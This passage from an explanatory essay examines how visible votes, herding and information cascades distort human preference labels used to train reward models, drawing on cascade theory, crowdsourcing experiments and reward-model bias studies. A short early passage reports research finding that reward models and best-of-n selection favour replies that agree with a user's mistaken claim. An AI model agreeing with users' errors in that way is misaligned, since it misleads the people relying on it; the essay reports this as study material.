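A shared leaning doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 60% of the time because length impresses them. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favor of the longer answer. More labels from the same raters only make that estimate more precise, and nothing in the labels distinguishes this habit from a real preference. Even the shift of three percentage points in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of stressed raters produces a gap of 0.12. With λ = 0.1,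 that gap multiplies the odds of the favored answer over the other by 3.3.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models for this kind of bias. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a correct one, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model generate several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the highest-scoring one agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average, and less often on the rest.

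Independent labeling doesn't remove such a leaning. A colleague who points out the user's mistake might reduce it, while a visible vote count could spread it to raters who didn't have it.

Reward models can also be biased in an unexpected direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. One picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise, but the other four did better when the correct solution was concise.

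Random labeling mistakes also harm reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset, after swapping the winner and loser in some pairs. Swapping a random 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Scores also followed response length more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

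Which labels were wrong mattered even more. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, most of the signal remained, but swapping them on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Raters are probably also easiest to sway on close pairs, so herding could cause errors where they harm the reward model most.

It is hard to say how many labels are wrong in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. But Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on about 37% of comparisons, so some of this noise may be ordinary difference of opinion.

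Correcting a shared leaning after training can cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from a reward model's scores. The language model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Another approach is to find and remove the biased labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that looks for training labels that hurt performance on a trusted set of comparisons. The method outperformed the other detectors in the paper's tests. For length, the trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. To use this method, a developer must therefore already have some labels without the leaning.

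### What a discussion has to beat

Averaging independent votes is a strong competitor to talking. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

If the same five people discuss the item and submit one shared label, that label has to be right more than 83.7% of the time to beat the vote. A discussion that raises each person's accuracy from 70% to 80% can therefore still leave the developer with a less accurate label than the vote would. The vote's margin also indicates how reliable each label is. If either answer was equally likely to be right beforehand, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time and a 3–2 vote only 70%.

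However, the 83.7% depends on every item being equally hard. If raters are instead right 95% of the time on half of the items and 45% of the time on the other half, they still average 70%, but the majority is right on 99.9% of the easy items and only 40.7% of the hard ones. That is 70.3% overall, so voting adds almost nothing, and a discussion would only have to beat 70.3% instead of 83.7%. These raters have never seen each other's labels, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.3 across the dataset because they tend to get the same items wrong.

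The headache question could be one of the hard items. Suppose the project counts the long answer as right because of the drug interaction, and only 40% of raters know enough to choose it. A majority of five is then right 31.7% of the time, and adding voters lowers that rate. One rater who explains the interaction could help more than any number of extra votes. The case for letting raters talk is therefore strongest for items that most of them get wrong for a reason someone in the group can explain.

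Settling differences in what raters are looking for may also help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. Stating what the preference in each pair was about helped avoid such conflicts, and doing so doesn't require raters to see each other's votes.

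### Why more agreement doesn't mean more accuracy

Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time are both right on 49% of items, both wrong on 9%, and disagree on the other 42%. If they discuss every disagreement until one gives in, their agreement rises from 58% to 100%. Their accuracy becomes 49% plus the percentage of items on which they disagreed and the wrong rater gave in.

If the correct rater wins 80% of disagreements, accuracy rises to 83%. If each rater is equally likely to win, it stays at 70%. If the correct rater wins only 30% of the time, perhaps because the other is more senior or confident, it falls to 62%. Agreement is 100% in all three cases, so the developer needs the private first labels and some items with known answers to tell them apart.

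### When each pair has only one label

Projects that collect a single label per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, have no split in raters' votes on each pair to distort. Training treats the chosen answer as certain to win. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry formula reaches a probability of 1 only when the score gap is infinite. The gap normally stays finite because other raters choose differently on similar pairs.

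Suppose 100 pairs offer nearly the same choice between a short answer and a thorough one, and 70% of raters prefer short answers. With one independent label per pair, about 70 of the 100 labels favor the short answer, and the fitted reward gap is 0.85, the same as if 100 people had labeled a single pair.

If the developer instead collects five independent labels per pair and keeps only the majority choice, about 84 of the 100 final labels favor the short answer and the gap rises to 1.64. Reducing several labels to one therefore widens the gap even when raters haven't seen each other's votes. If the five raters discuss each pair and the more popular taste always prevails, all 100 labels favor the short answer and the labels put no upper limit on the gap. Moving from 70 to 84 labels is an improvement when the majority is right about a question of fact, but on a question of taste it hides almost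 half of the people who disagreed.

### Discounting judges who agree too much

A project that already has correlated votes can try to give them less weight. The Amazon Science article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (August 2026) describes a method for panels of language models that vote yes or no. If eight of ten judges call a passage relevant, a simple count treats their votes as eight independent pieces of evidence, although several of the judges may share a blind spot.

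*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, sets out the mathematics for combining correlated labels. The method starts by guessing the probability that each item's true label is yes. It uses those guesses to estimate how reliable each judge is and how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, then uses these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. In the simpler version, the result is still a weighted vote, but judges who mostly duplicate each other get less weight. The method needs human labels only to check the results.

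With ten judges, it was right on 91.2% of items in a relevance test, compared with 82.0% for a vote weighted by each judge's estimated reliability. The figures were 79.2% and 69.4% on toxic language, and 80.6% and 73.7% on summaries.

Kohli got much less from reweighting. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of equally good independent judges, even when correct answers were available to set the weights. One method that did account for correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Discounting can only stop the developer from counting the same evidence twice, and no set of weights can recover the right answer if all ten judges make the same mistake.

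The Amazon method would also be hard to apply to people, because it has to estimate the connection between every pair of judges. Ten models form only 45 pairs, and all of them can judge every item. MultiPref has about 200 human raters, who form about 19,900 pairs, and two raters share only about three items on average. A developer could instead estimate one correlation for each team or vendor and another for raters who saw the same earlier votes, but the second would require a record of which votes each rater had seen.

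## How can visible labels turn early mistakes into consensus?

Raters who see earlier labels can all settle on a wrong answer even if each is honest, careful and only trying to be right. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently explained how this can happen. Both economics papers describe people who choose in turn and see what earlier people chose, but not why. In one example from the second paper, a journal referee learns that another journal has already rejected the manuscript. The referee can't judge quality perfectly, so it is reasonable to lean toward rejection. If that referee also rejects it, a third referee has two rejections to take into account.

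In an information cascade, each person rationally copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence, so later choices add no information.

### Why the third rater copies

Suppose raters label the headache item one at a time, and each sees all the earlier labels but not the reasons for them. The short answer A and the long answer B start out equally likely to be right. Each rater forms a private impression that is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and tosses a coin if the evidence seems evenly balanced. Suppose B is in fact right, because of the drug interaction.

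Owen labels first, so he has only his own impression to go on, and he picks A. The second rater sees his label. If her impression also favors A, she picks A. If it favors B, the two impressions cancel out because they are equally reliable, so she tosses a coin. Say she picks A too.

Ruth comes third. She half remembers something about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, so her impression favors B. But she has to ask how likely two A labels would be under each possibility. The 0.5 in these sums is the coin toss:

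If A is right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

If B is right: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

The two labels therefore favor A by 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3.05 to 1. Ruth's own impression favors B by only 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Together they give odds of 1.31 to 1 for A, a probability of 57%, so she picks A.

The third rater would have picked A whichever answer her own impression favored, so her label reveals nothing about what she thought. The fourth rater can work this out and is therefore in the same position she was in, as is every rater after that. Even if thirty-five of fifty raters privately leaned toward the right answer, the record would show fifty labels for A, with the last forty-eight based on the first two.

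### How often the consensus is wrong

Write p for the chance that a private impression is right. After two raters, a correct cascade has started with probability p(p + 1)/2, which is 59.5% when p is 0.7. A wrong one has started with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the two labels differ and cancel, and the third rater starts afresh as if first in line. The long-run chance C of a correct cascade therefore satisfies C = p(p + 1)/2 + p(1 − p)C, which gives

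C = p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)) = 1.19/1.58 = 75.3%

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten raters go by without one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

A long line of raters who see each other's labels reaches the right consensus 75.3% of the time, while one rater working alone is right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three independent raters is right more often than either.

| Private impression right | Long line, labels visible | Majority of 3 independent | Majority of 5 independent |
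|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

If eleven raters label independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. When raters label in turn and see the earlier labels, adding more raters hardly helps. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that seeing earlier choices always closes less than half of the gap between one person's accuracy and 100%. For people who are right 70% of the time, it closes about a sixth of the gap, raising accuracy to about 75%.

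The consensus also looks far more reliable than it is. If ten independent raters with 70% accuracy all chose A, the probability that A is right would be 99.98%, but if they had seen each other's labels, it would be only 75.3%. The outcome also depends on the order of the raters. If two who lean toward A label before two who lean toward B, everyone chooses A, while in the reverse order everyone chooses B.

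The loss of accuracy depends on the private impressions being independent. In the earlier example of easy items (95% right) and hard ones (45%), five independent votes gave a correct majority on 70.3% of items. If raters in a long line follow the copying rule on every item, they reach the right consensus on 97.2% of the easy items and 43.4% of the hard ones, which also averages 70.3%. Copying does no more harm than voting on items that mislead most people. But independent votes would split almost evenly on the hard items, so the developer would have a warning, while raters in the line would appear nearly unanimous on both kinds.

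### What prevents a cascade or breaks it

If the raters could see each other's evidence instead of just their labels, the problem would go away in time. Ruth might still pick A, but later raters would see her impression, and after enough impressions favoring B, someone would switch. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their original paper that people eventually reverse a cascade if they see the underlying signals, but never if they see only actions.

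Showing raters' confidence can have some of the same effect. Ruth picks A whatever her impression, but she would be 57% sure of it if she privately leaned toward B and 88% sure if she leaned toward A. If she records that number honestly, the fourth rater can tell which way she leaned. A strength rating such as "slightly better" or "much better" is a coarser version of this.

Adding options to the scale doesn't always help, though. The 2021 survey considers people who choose a point between 0 and 1, where the truth is one of the two ends and the penalty is the squared distance from it. If only the two ends are available, someone who is 70% sure follows their impression and expects a penalty of 0.3. Adding a midpoint lets them reduce that to 0.25, so everyone chooses it and nobody learns anything. Five options are much better than three when impressions are right 70% of the time, but even 49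 are no better than three when impressions are right only 51% of the time. A "no preference" button could work like the midpoint if raters who feel unsure use it to avoid a bad mistake.

Having unlimited options doesn't stop people from copying early mistakes if only an exact answer counts. In Banerjee's model, people choose any point on a line, and only the right one earns them anything. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that may be worthless. Copying someone who may have found the right point is therefore better than choosing one nearby.

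The example also assumes that all raters are equally reliable and know it. If everyone knew that Owen was right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second rater and everyone after would copy him. The whole line would then be right 71% of the time, less than the 75.3% it reached when all raters were equally reliable. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time would do much more good than harm by going first, but a senior reviewer who is only slightly better than the raters would do more harm than good. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

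A better-informed rater who arrives late can break a cascade. However many labels are visible, together they give odds of only 3.05 to 1 in favor of the consensus, so a rater whose own impression is right more than 75.3% of the time should trust it even if a hundred colleagues all disagree. A single public note can also break the cascade if it gives evidence for B as strong as one rater's impression, because the next rater who privately leans toward B will then pick B.

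In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) worked out what happens when impressions vary in strength. If there is always some chance, however small, that the next person has overwhelming evidence, a wrong consensus eventually breaks and people settle on the right answer. If there is a limit to how strong anyone's evidence can be, they may settle on the wrong answer permanently. On the headache item, a rater who looks up the interaction has nearly conclusive evidence, but according to the survey, people eventually stop acquiring evidence if doing so takes even a little time or effort. A rater with a 15-minute limit who sees eight matching labels has little reason to spend a minute searching.

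Smith and Sørensen also consider people who want different things, as most preference raters do. Each type of person may then form its own herd. Or the group may end up in what they call confounded learning, where choices stay split forever and the history no longer helps anyone decide. Suppose a new rater sees that 60% of earlier raters chose the short answer. This could mean that the short answer is medically sound, or that it is unsafe but many raters like brevity. If both explanations predict the same split, more labels won't separate them. Written reasons could, because they would show whether raters chose the answer for being "shorter" or for having "no dangerous interaction".

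### How much people really copy

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with students and two urns. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students in turn drew a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from, earning $2 if they were right. Each student heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

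This shows that people can reason the way the model requires, but later work suggests that they usually trust themselves more than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own evidence, they failed to do so most of the time. On average, they went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so.

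*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's paper of the same main title, found a smaller bias in largely the same data. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the private signals from the balls people drew, while the comment used the true reliability, which participants knew from the instructions. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, up from 44% in the original analysis, and earned 87% of what they could have. They needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before they followed. When sticking with their own evidence was the better choice, they did so 92% of the time. Both analyses found that people copy less than the model predicts.

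This stubbornness helps later raters. When the second rater's impression conflicts with the first label, they follow their impression instead of tossing a coin, so two matching labels reflect two matching private impressions. With coin tosses, the second label might have matched only by chance. If everyone favors their own impression in this way, the third rater still copies two matching labels, but the chance of a correct cascade rises from 75.3% to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84.5%. That is about as accurate as a majority vote of five independent raters, but adding more raters who see the earlier labels doesn't improve it.

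People with strong evidence make the opposite mistake and follow others too readily. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), some participants watched others guess in turn and then guessed privately. Those with the best signals, which were right 18 times out of 21, should never have followed the others against their own signal. Their own evidence was worth odds of 6 to 1, while a run of matching guesses carried the information of at most two weaker signals, worth about 4 to 1. Yet when guesses against their signal outnumbered guesses for it by four or more, the average participant in this group followed the majority. These participants would have earned more if they hadn't seen anyone else's guesses. Participants with the weakest signals relied on them too much.

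When only one rater knows about a drug interaction, that rater's label matters most, but seeing five or six contrary labels may be enough to make them abandon it.

### Copying to be right and copying to fit in

In all of these experiments, people had good reason to copy because others might know something they didn't. People also copy to avoid standing out. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, summarized in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), showed this second motive by using a task that hardly anyone gets wrong. Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer in about 37% of those 12 rounds, while people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of participants never went along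 with the group's wrong answer.

Some participants told Asch afterwards that they had thought the group must be right. Others had known it was wrong but gave its answer anyway. In a variation where participants heard the others' answers but wrote down their own privately, they conformed much less often. In Deutsch and Gerard (1955), people who answered anonymously from separate booths also conformed less than people who sat face to face, but they still conformed. Answering privately spares people the embarrassment of disagreeing, but they can still suspect that the others saw something they missed.

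Anonymous online raters mostly have the first motive, because a vote count still looks like evidence even if nobody will disapprove of them for choosing B. They may also have a financial motive if the vendor drops people who often disagree with others, and they can see from a visible count which label is safe. Raters in a consensus meeting have all of these motives and also face a colleague who may be senior, impatient or domineering.

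The remedy depends on the raters' motive. Ruth's note about the interaction can overturn a cascade, because the raters in it are only slightly more confident in A than in B. The note may not change the label of a rater who already knows that B is better and picked A to end the meeting.

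## What happens to ratings when earlier ratings are shown?

In a paid labeling task that resembles preference work, people labeled less accurately when they could see how earlier workers had voted. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at three cents a label. For each label, a worker read a short description of a topic and then a web page, medical journal article or news story, and marked whether it was relevant to the topic. Eickhoff counted a label as correct if it matched an earlier judgment by experts working for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

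### False and true vote counts

In the first experiment, Eickhoff showed workers a tally of how many of ten earlier workers had supposedly marked a document as relevant. The tallies were invented and had nothing to do with the documents, so they gave workers no information about relevance. The experiment used 100 topic-document pairs from each of the three collections, half of them relevant. The higher the tally, the more often workers marked a document as relevant, whether it was or not. Low tallies reduced relevant labels somewhat less than high tallies increased them, and tallies between four and six had little effect.

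Eickhoff's workers matched the experts about 80% of the time when they couldn't see earlier votes and 76% when they saw the true count, even though a real tally contains some information that would have made them more accurate if they had used it well. Eickhoff attributes the loss to early wrong votes that later workers followed. On the same pairs, agreement with the existing majority rose sharply as votes accumulated when workers could see the votes, but only slightly when they couldn't.

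A larger test covered 4,500 pairs, 500 from each of nine sets of topics, with three workers per pair. Accuracy was 79% with the tally hidden and 69% with it shown. It fell in all nine sets, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The biggest drop was in a set of news stories, from 82% to 60%. In two of the three medical sets, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but workers there were right only about 70% of the time even with the tally hidden.

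Copying alone doesn't easily explain a ten-point loss. A worker who reads nothing and repeats the first worker's label is right as often as the first worker. Copying can lower average accuracy if it happens mostly on documents that mislead most people, because workers who would have been right then copy a wrong label. But three votes per pair limit how much accuracy can fall this way. Suppose the first worker saw an empty tally and was right 79% of the time. For the average vote to be right 69% of the time, the second and third workers must have averaged only 64%, and they would have done better by copying the first label every time.

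Some workers may therefore have read less carefully once the screen suggested an answer, which would be understandable at three cents a label. Eickhoff's accuracy figures can't confirm this, but a project could check by recording how long raters spend on each item. If this explanation is right, showing the count also means that raters do less of the reading the developer is paying for.

Workers' own earlier labels could also make their final labels less accurate. In another of Eickhoff's experiments, workers first had to judge a document from its age, its length and a meaningless random number called the "k-Index". They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. Their first labels were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Their final labels were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. Accuracy didn't suffer when workers saw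 the text first and the useless details second. A project that asks for a private first label should therefore let raters read both answers in full before they record it, because they may otherwise stick to a guess.

### Ranking models trained on the labels

Eickhoff then trained models on the labels to rank search results, and tested the rankings against the experts' judgments using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). This measure is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. In its usual form, a relevant document in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 point for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The total is divided by the highest total any ordering could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

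Suppose two documents in a list are relevant. The best ordering puts them first and second and scores 1.63 points. A model that puts them first and third scores 1.5 points, for an nDCG of 0.92. If it puts them fourth and fifth, it scores 0.82 points, for an nDCG of 0.50.

Eickhoff trained LambdaMART models, which combine many decision trees, and DRMM models, which are neural networks. For comparison, BM25 is a standard formula that needs no training and scores documents by the words they share with the query.

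| Documents | Model | Trained on labels made with tally hidden | Trained on labels made with tally shown | BM25, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | LambdaMART | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Web | DRMM | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Medical | LambdaMART | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Medical | DRMM | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| News | LambdaMART | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| News | DRMM | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Five of the six losses were statistically significant. The exception was LambdaMART on medical articles, which barely changed. The neural network lost the most. When trained on labels from workers who had seen the tally, it produced worse rankings on all three collections than BM25 did with no labels.

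The labels also became less useful for comparing existing systems. Eickhoff ranked search systems from past research competitions twice, once by the experts' labels and once by the workers', and measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning identical. For the 1995 news competition, the match was 0.86 with the tally hidden and 0.65 with it shown. For one medical competition, it was 0.79 either way. AI developers also use preference labels to decide which of two models is better, so a visible tally could mislead them even if they never trained on the labels.

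### How far this carries over to reward models

Ranking models and reward models both learn from human labels to score texts, and their users care mainly about which text scores higher. Eickhoff's results are therefore more relevant to preference labeling than experiments with urns or line lengths, but the size of the loss may be different for reward models.

Eickhoff gathered 1,000 to 2,000 labeled pairs for each collection. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands, and the reward models trained on them start out as pretrained language models. Such a model may tolerate more bad labels, as Wu's reward models did when a few labels were swapped at random. But errors copied from an early vote aren't random, so that tolerance may not extend to them.

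The tasks also differ. Experts can usually agree on whether a document is about a given topic. But if four of five earlier raters preferred the short headache answer because they like short answers, a sixth who goes along with them has hidden their own preference, without necessarily making a mistake. Eickhoff's accuracy measure would miss that loss because it counts only disagreements with the experts.

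A developer could run the same test on preference data fairly easily. The developer would randomly assign raters to see or not see the true tally, train one reward model on each set of labels, and test both models on labels from other raters who saw no tally.

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve questions that researchers can ask about a labeling task before they start. The third is whether the design gives workers some notion of how other people have evaluated the items. Those people can be customers as well as other workers. In the paper's running example, high customer ratings could sway workers who are deciding whether a product is relevant to the search "paella pan". Draws and colleagues also reviewed three years of papers from a leading crowdsourcing conference and found that biases of this kind could have affected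 most of the studies, but that researchers rarely checked for or reported them.

### A planted vote and a false claim of popularity

Vote tallies usually reflect both good judgment and luck, which makes their influence on later voters hard to measure. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated the two with an experiment on a news site. They gave some new comments a single up-vote and others a single down-vote at random, so the comments in each group were equally good on average.

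The fake up-vote made later readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. The fake down-vote had no matching effect, because readers who disagreed with it gave the comment extra up-votes, which mostly corrected the score. Errors from early votes therefore didn't cancel out, which is a particular concern for preference datasets built from Reddit scores. The effect is harder to predict when raters choose between two answers, because a vote for one is also a vote against the other.

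Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, asked people to choose the better of two answers. The questions had numerical answers that are hard to judge by eye, such as the number of dots in a picture or how many times larger one shape is than another. Both answers were random numbers, shown in random order. About 1,200 participants made these choices. Half saw only the answers. The other half also read that the first answer was the most popular, although it had been picked at random.

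Without the claim of popularity, participants chose the first answer 52% of the time, close to the 50% that a random order should produce. With the claim, they did so 59% of the time. A difference of seven percentage points can matter a lot on close questions.

Burghardt and colleagues fitted a simple model to the choices. With probability r, a person picks at random. Otherwise, with probability p, they pick the first answer regardless of quality. In all other cases they pick the answer closer to their own estimate. If s is the chance that the first answer is closer, then

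P(first answer chosen) = r/2 + (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)s)

The best fit was r = 0.28 and p = 0.05 without the popularity claim, and r = 0.08 and p = 0.21 with it. These values imply that people picked at random 28% of the time without the claim and 8% with it, and automatically took the first answer 4% of the time without it and 19% with it. They relied on their own estimate 68% of the time without the claim and 73% with it. The claim therefore mainly led people who would have guessed to take the first answer instead.

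That leaves individual accuracy unchanged but makes a majority vote less reliable. Take a question on which 60% of people's own estimates favor the better answer. According to the fitted model, if the claim is equally likely to be attached to either answer, the average participant picks the better answer 57% of the time with or without it. Without the claim, the better answer gets 59% of the votes if it is listed first and 55% if it is listed second, so a large enough group gets the question right in both cases. With the claim, the better answer gets 67% if it is called popular but only 48% if the other answer is. A large group is then right only when the claim is attached to the better answer, which is half the time.

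If s now stands for the share of people whose own estimates favor the better answer, the formula gives the point at which this happens. When the other answer is listed first and called popular, the better answer still wins a majority only if

s > 1/(2(1 − p))

With p = 0.21, the threshold is about 63%. The false claim has no lasting effect on questions where one answer is clearly better, but it determines the outcome on closer ones.

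On a real site, an answer's apparent popularity would come from earlier votes, so a worse answer's early lead can sustain itself. Burghardt and colleagues simulated a page that always lists the answer with more votes first. When the two answers were close in quality, the worse one often stayed on top even after 20,000 votes, and usually did if it started with a few extra votes.

They also worked out a correction, based on the idea that a vote for the second-listed answer is stronger evidence of quality than a vote for the first. A program can use p, r and the order each voter saw to estimate which answer people would prefer on quality alone. In their simulations, this did at least as well as ranking by popularity, and often better after 20 to 50 votes. The correction needs a record of what each voter saw. A site without that record could list answers in random order, or hide the counts until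 enough people have voted.

### More accurate people, less accurate averages

Seeing other people's answers can make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate, whereas Eickhoff's workers became less accurate individually. Zhi Da and Xing Huang found this in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' earnings per share. The paper covers 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, and includes experiments in which the site randomly varied what users could see. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Huang teaches, the users' average forecast beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates, and 64% when they couldn't.

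Individual forecasts were more accurate when forecasters could see each other's forecasts, but the averages were less accurate because the forecasters' errors were more correlated. Suppose ten people forecast earnings independently and are each typically off by 10 cents. Their average is typically off by 10/√10, or about 3 cents. If seeing each other's numbers reduces the typical individual error to 8 cents but gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by √((64/10) × (1 + 9 × 0.5)), or about 6 cents, nearly twice as much as before.

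A company that checked its forecasters one at a time would wrongly conclude that sharing helps, and a data vendor that scores raters one at a time could make the same mistake. Herding on Estimize did the most harm when influential users forecast early, much as the first few labels matter most in a cascade. In October 2015 the site began hiding others' estimates from users until they had entered their own.

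Forecasters may have benefited individually because a number contains more information than a vote. Someone who expected 90 cents and sees estimates around $1.10 can settle on $1.00 and keep part of their own view. A preference rater who must choose A or B can't compromise this way, although an option like "slightly better" allows some adjustment.

### Visible answers that did little harm

How a site displays earlier answers can matter as much as whether it displays them. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected roughly half a million answers from about 1,700 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, from dog breeds and logic puzzles to the price of household goods. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no other answers. The second saw the running consensus, which was the three most common answers in order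 or, for numerical questions, the median so far. The third saw the three most recent answers, and the fourth saw three answers from the people who had said they were most confident.

For multiple-choice questions, Simoiu and colleagues took the most common answer in each group as the crowd's answer and checked whether it was right.

| What participants saw | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right |
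|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 71% |
| Running consensus | 67% |

Only the running consensus made a significant difference. There were 600 multiple-choice questions, so it cost the crowd about 30 correct answers.

The first three people to answer a question never saw anyone else's answer, so luck determined whether the early answers were good. When they were bad, the consensus group didn't recover, even though participants could see how few answers the consensus was based on. The groups that saw recent or confident answers did. One likely reason is that a bad answer drops off a list of recent answers once three more people have responded, while a running consensus still includes it. Three individual answers may also disagree, which reminds people that the question is hard.

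On numerical questions, the evidence against showing the consensus is weaker. The crowd's answer was better than 66% of individual answers when people saw no other answers, and better than 63% when they saw the consensus. But the crowd's average relative error fell from 22% to 19% when people saw the consensus, and was lower still when they saw recent or confident answers. Seeing the median may have prevented very large errors on a few questions while making the crowd slightly less accurate on many others. The two measures can therefore give opposite results, and a developer would have to decide whether a few large errors or many small ones matter more.

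There is also some evidence that visible votes can help. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, built two short online courses, one on programming and one on painting styles. Ten participants answered practice questions and explained their answers. New participants, in groups of 25, then up-voted the explanations they thought were good. Three groups saw the running vote counts, with the most popular explanations at the top, and a fourth saw the explanations in random order without counts. For each group, about 100 learners then studied its two highest-voted explanations and took a test.

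Learners who studied explanations picked by the groups with visible votes reported learning more than those who studied the independent group's picks. They also reported learning more than people who studied explanations chosen by the researchers, but that difference is not significant under a stricter threshold. Their average test scores were higher than those of learners who studied the independent group's picks, but not significantly so. Professors who had not taken part in the study graded the explanations and found no significant difference between those picked with visible votes and those picked without.

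People's sense of how much they learned isn't a very good measure of what they learned. In this study, learners' ratings of their own skill after the course correlated at only about 0.31 with their test scores. Celis and colleagues think the test was too weak to detect a real benefit, which is possible. But there was also only one group of independent voters, so some of its disadvantage could be due to chance in which explanations those 25 people picked.

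Even if the benefit is real, preference raters might not share it. A voter who faces ten explanations may not read them all carefully, and visible votes direct attention to those that others found useful. A preference rater normally has only two answers and is supposed to read both. Visible votes would be more useful to raters who had to find the best of many answers, or check a long answer for an error a colleague had already noticed. A note pointing to the error would help more than a vote count, though.

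Another null result comes from reviewers who had already written their own reviews before discussing a paper. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, by Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, reports a trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. For some papers, the organizers asked a reviewer who liked the paper to open the discussion, and for others, a reviewer who didn't. If the other reviewers tended to follow the first speaker, papers with a favorable opening should have been accepted more often. The researchers found no evidence that they were.

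Preference raters who recorded a label before discussing it might be just as resistant to the influence of whoever speaks first. But the reviewers in the trial had spent far longer on each paper than most raters spend on a pair of answers, and had written down their reasons. The trial also compared only different orders of speaking. Reviewers discussed the papers in both groups, so it can't show whether the discussion itself improved decisions, or whether senior or insistent reviewers got their way regardless of who began.

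### AI reviewers who read each other's reviews

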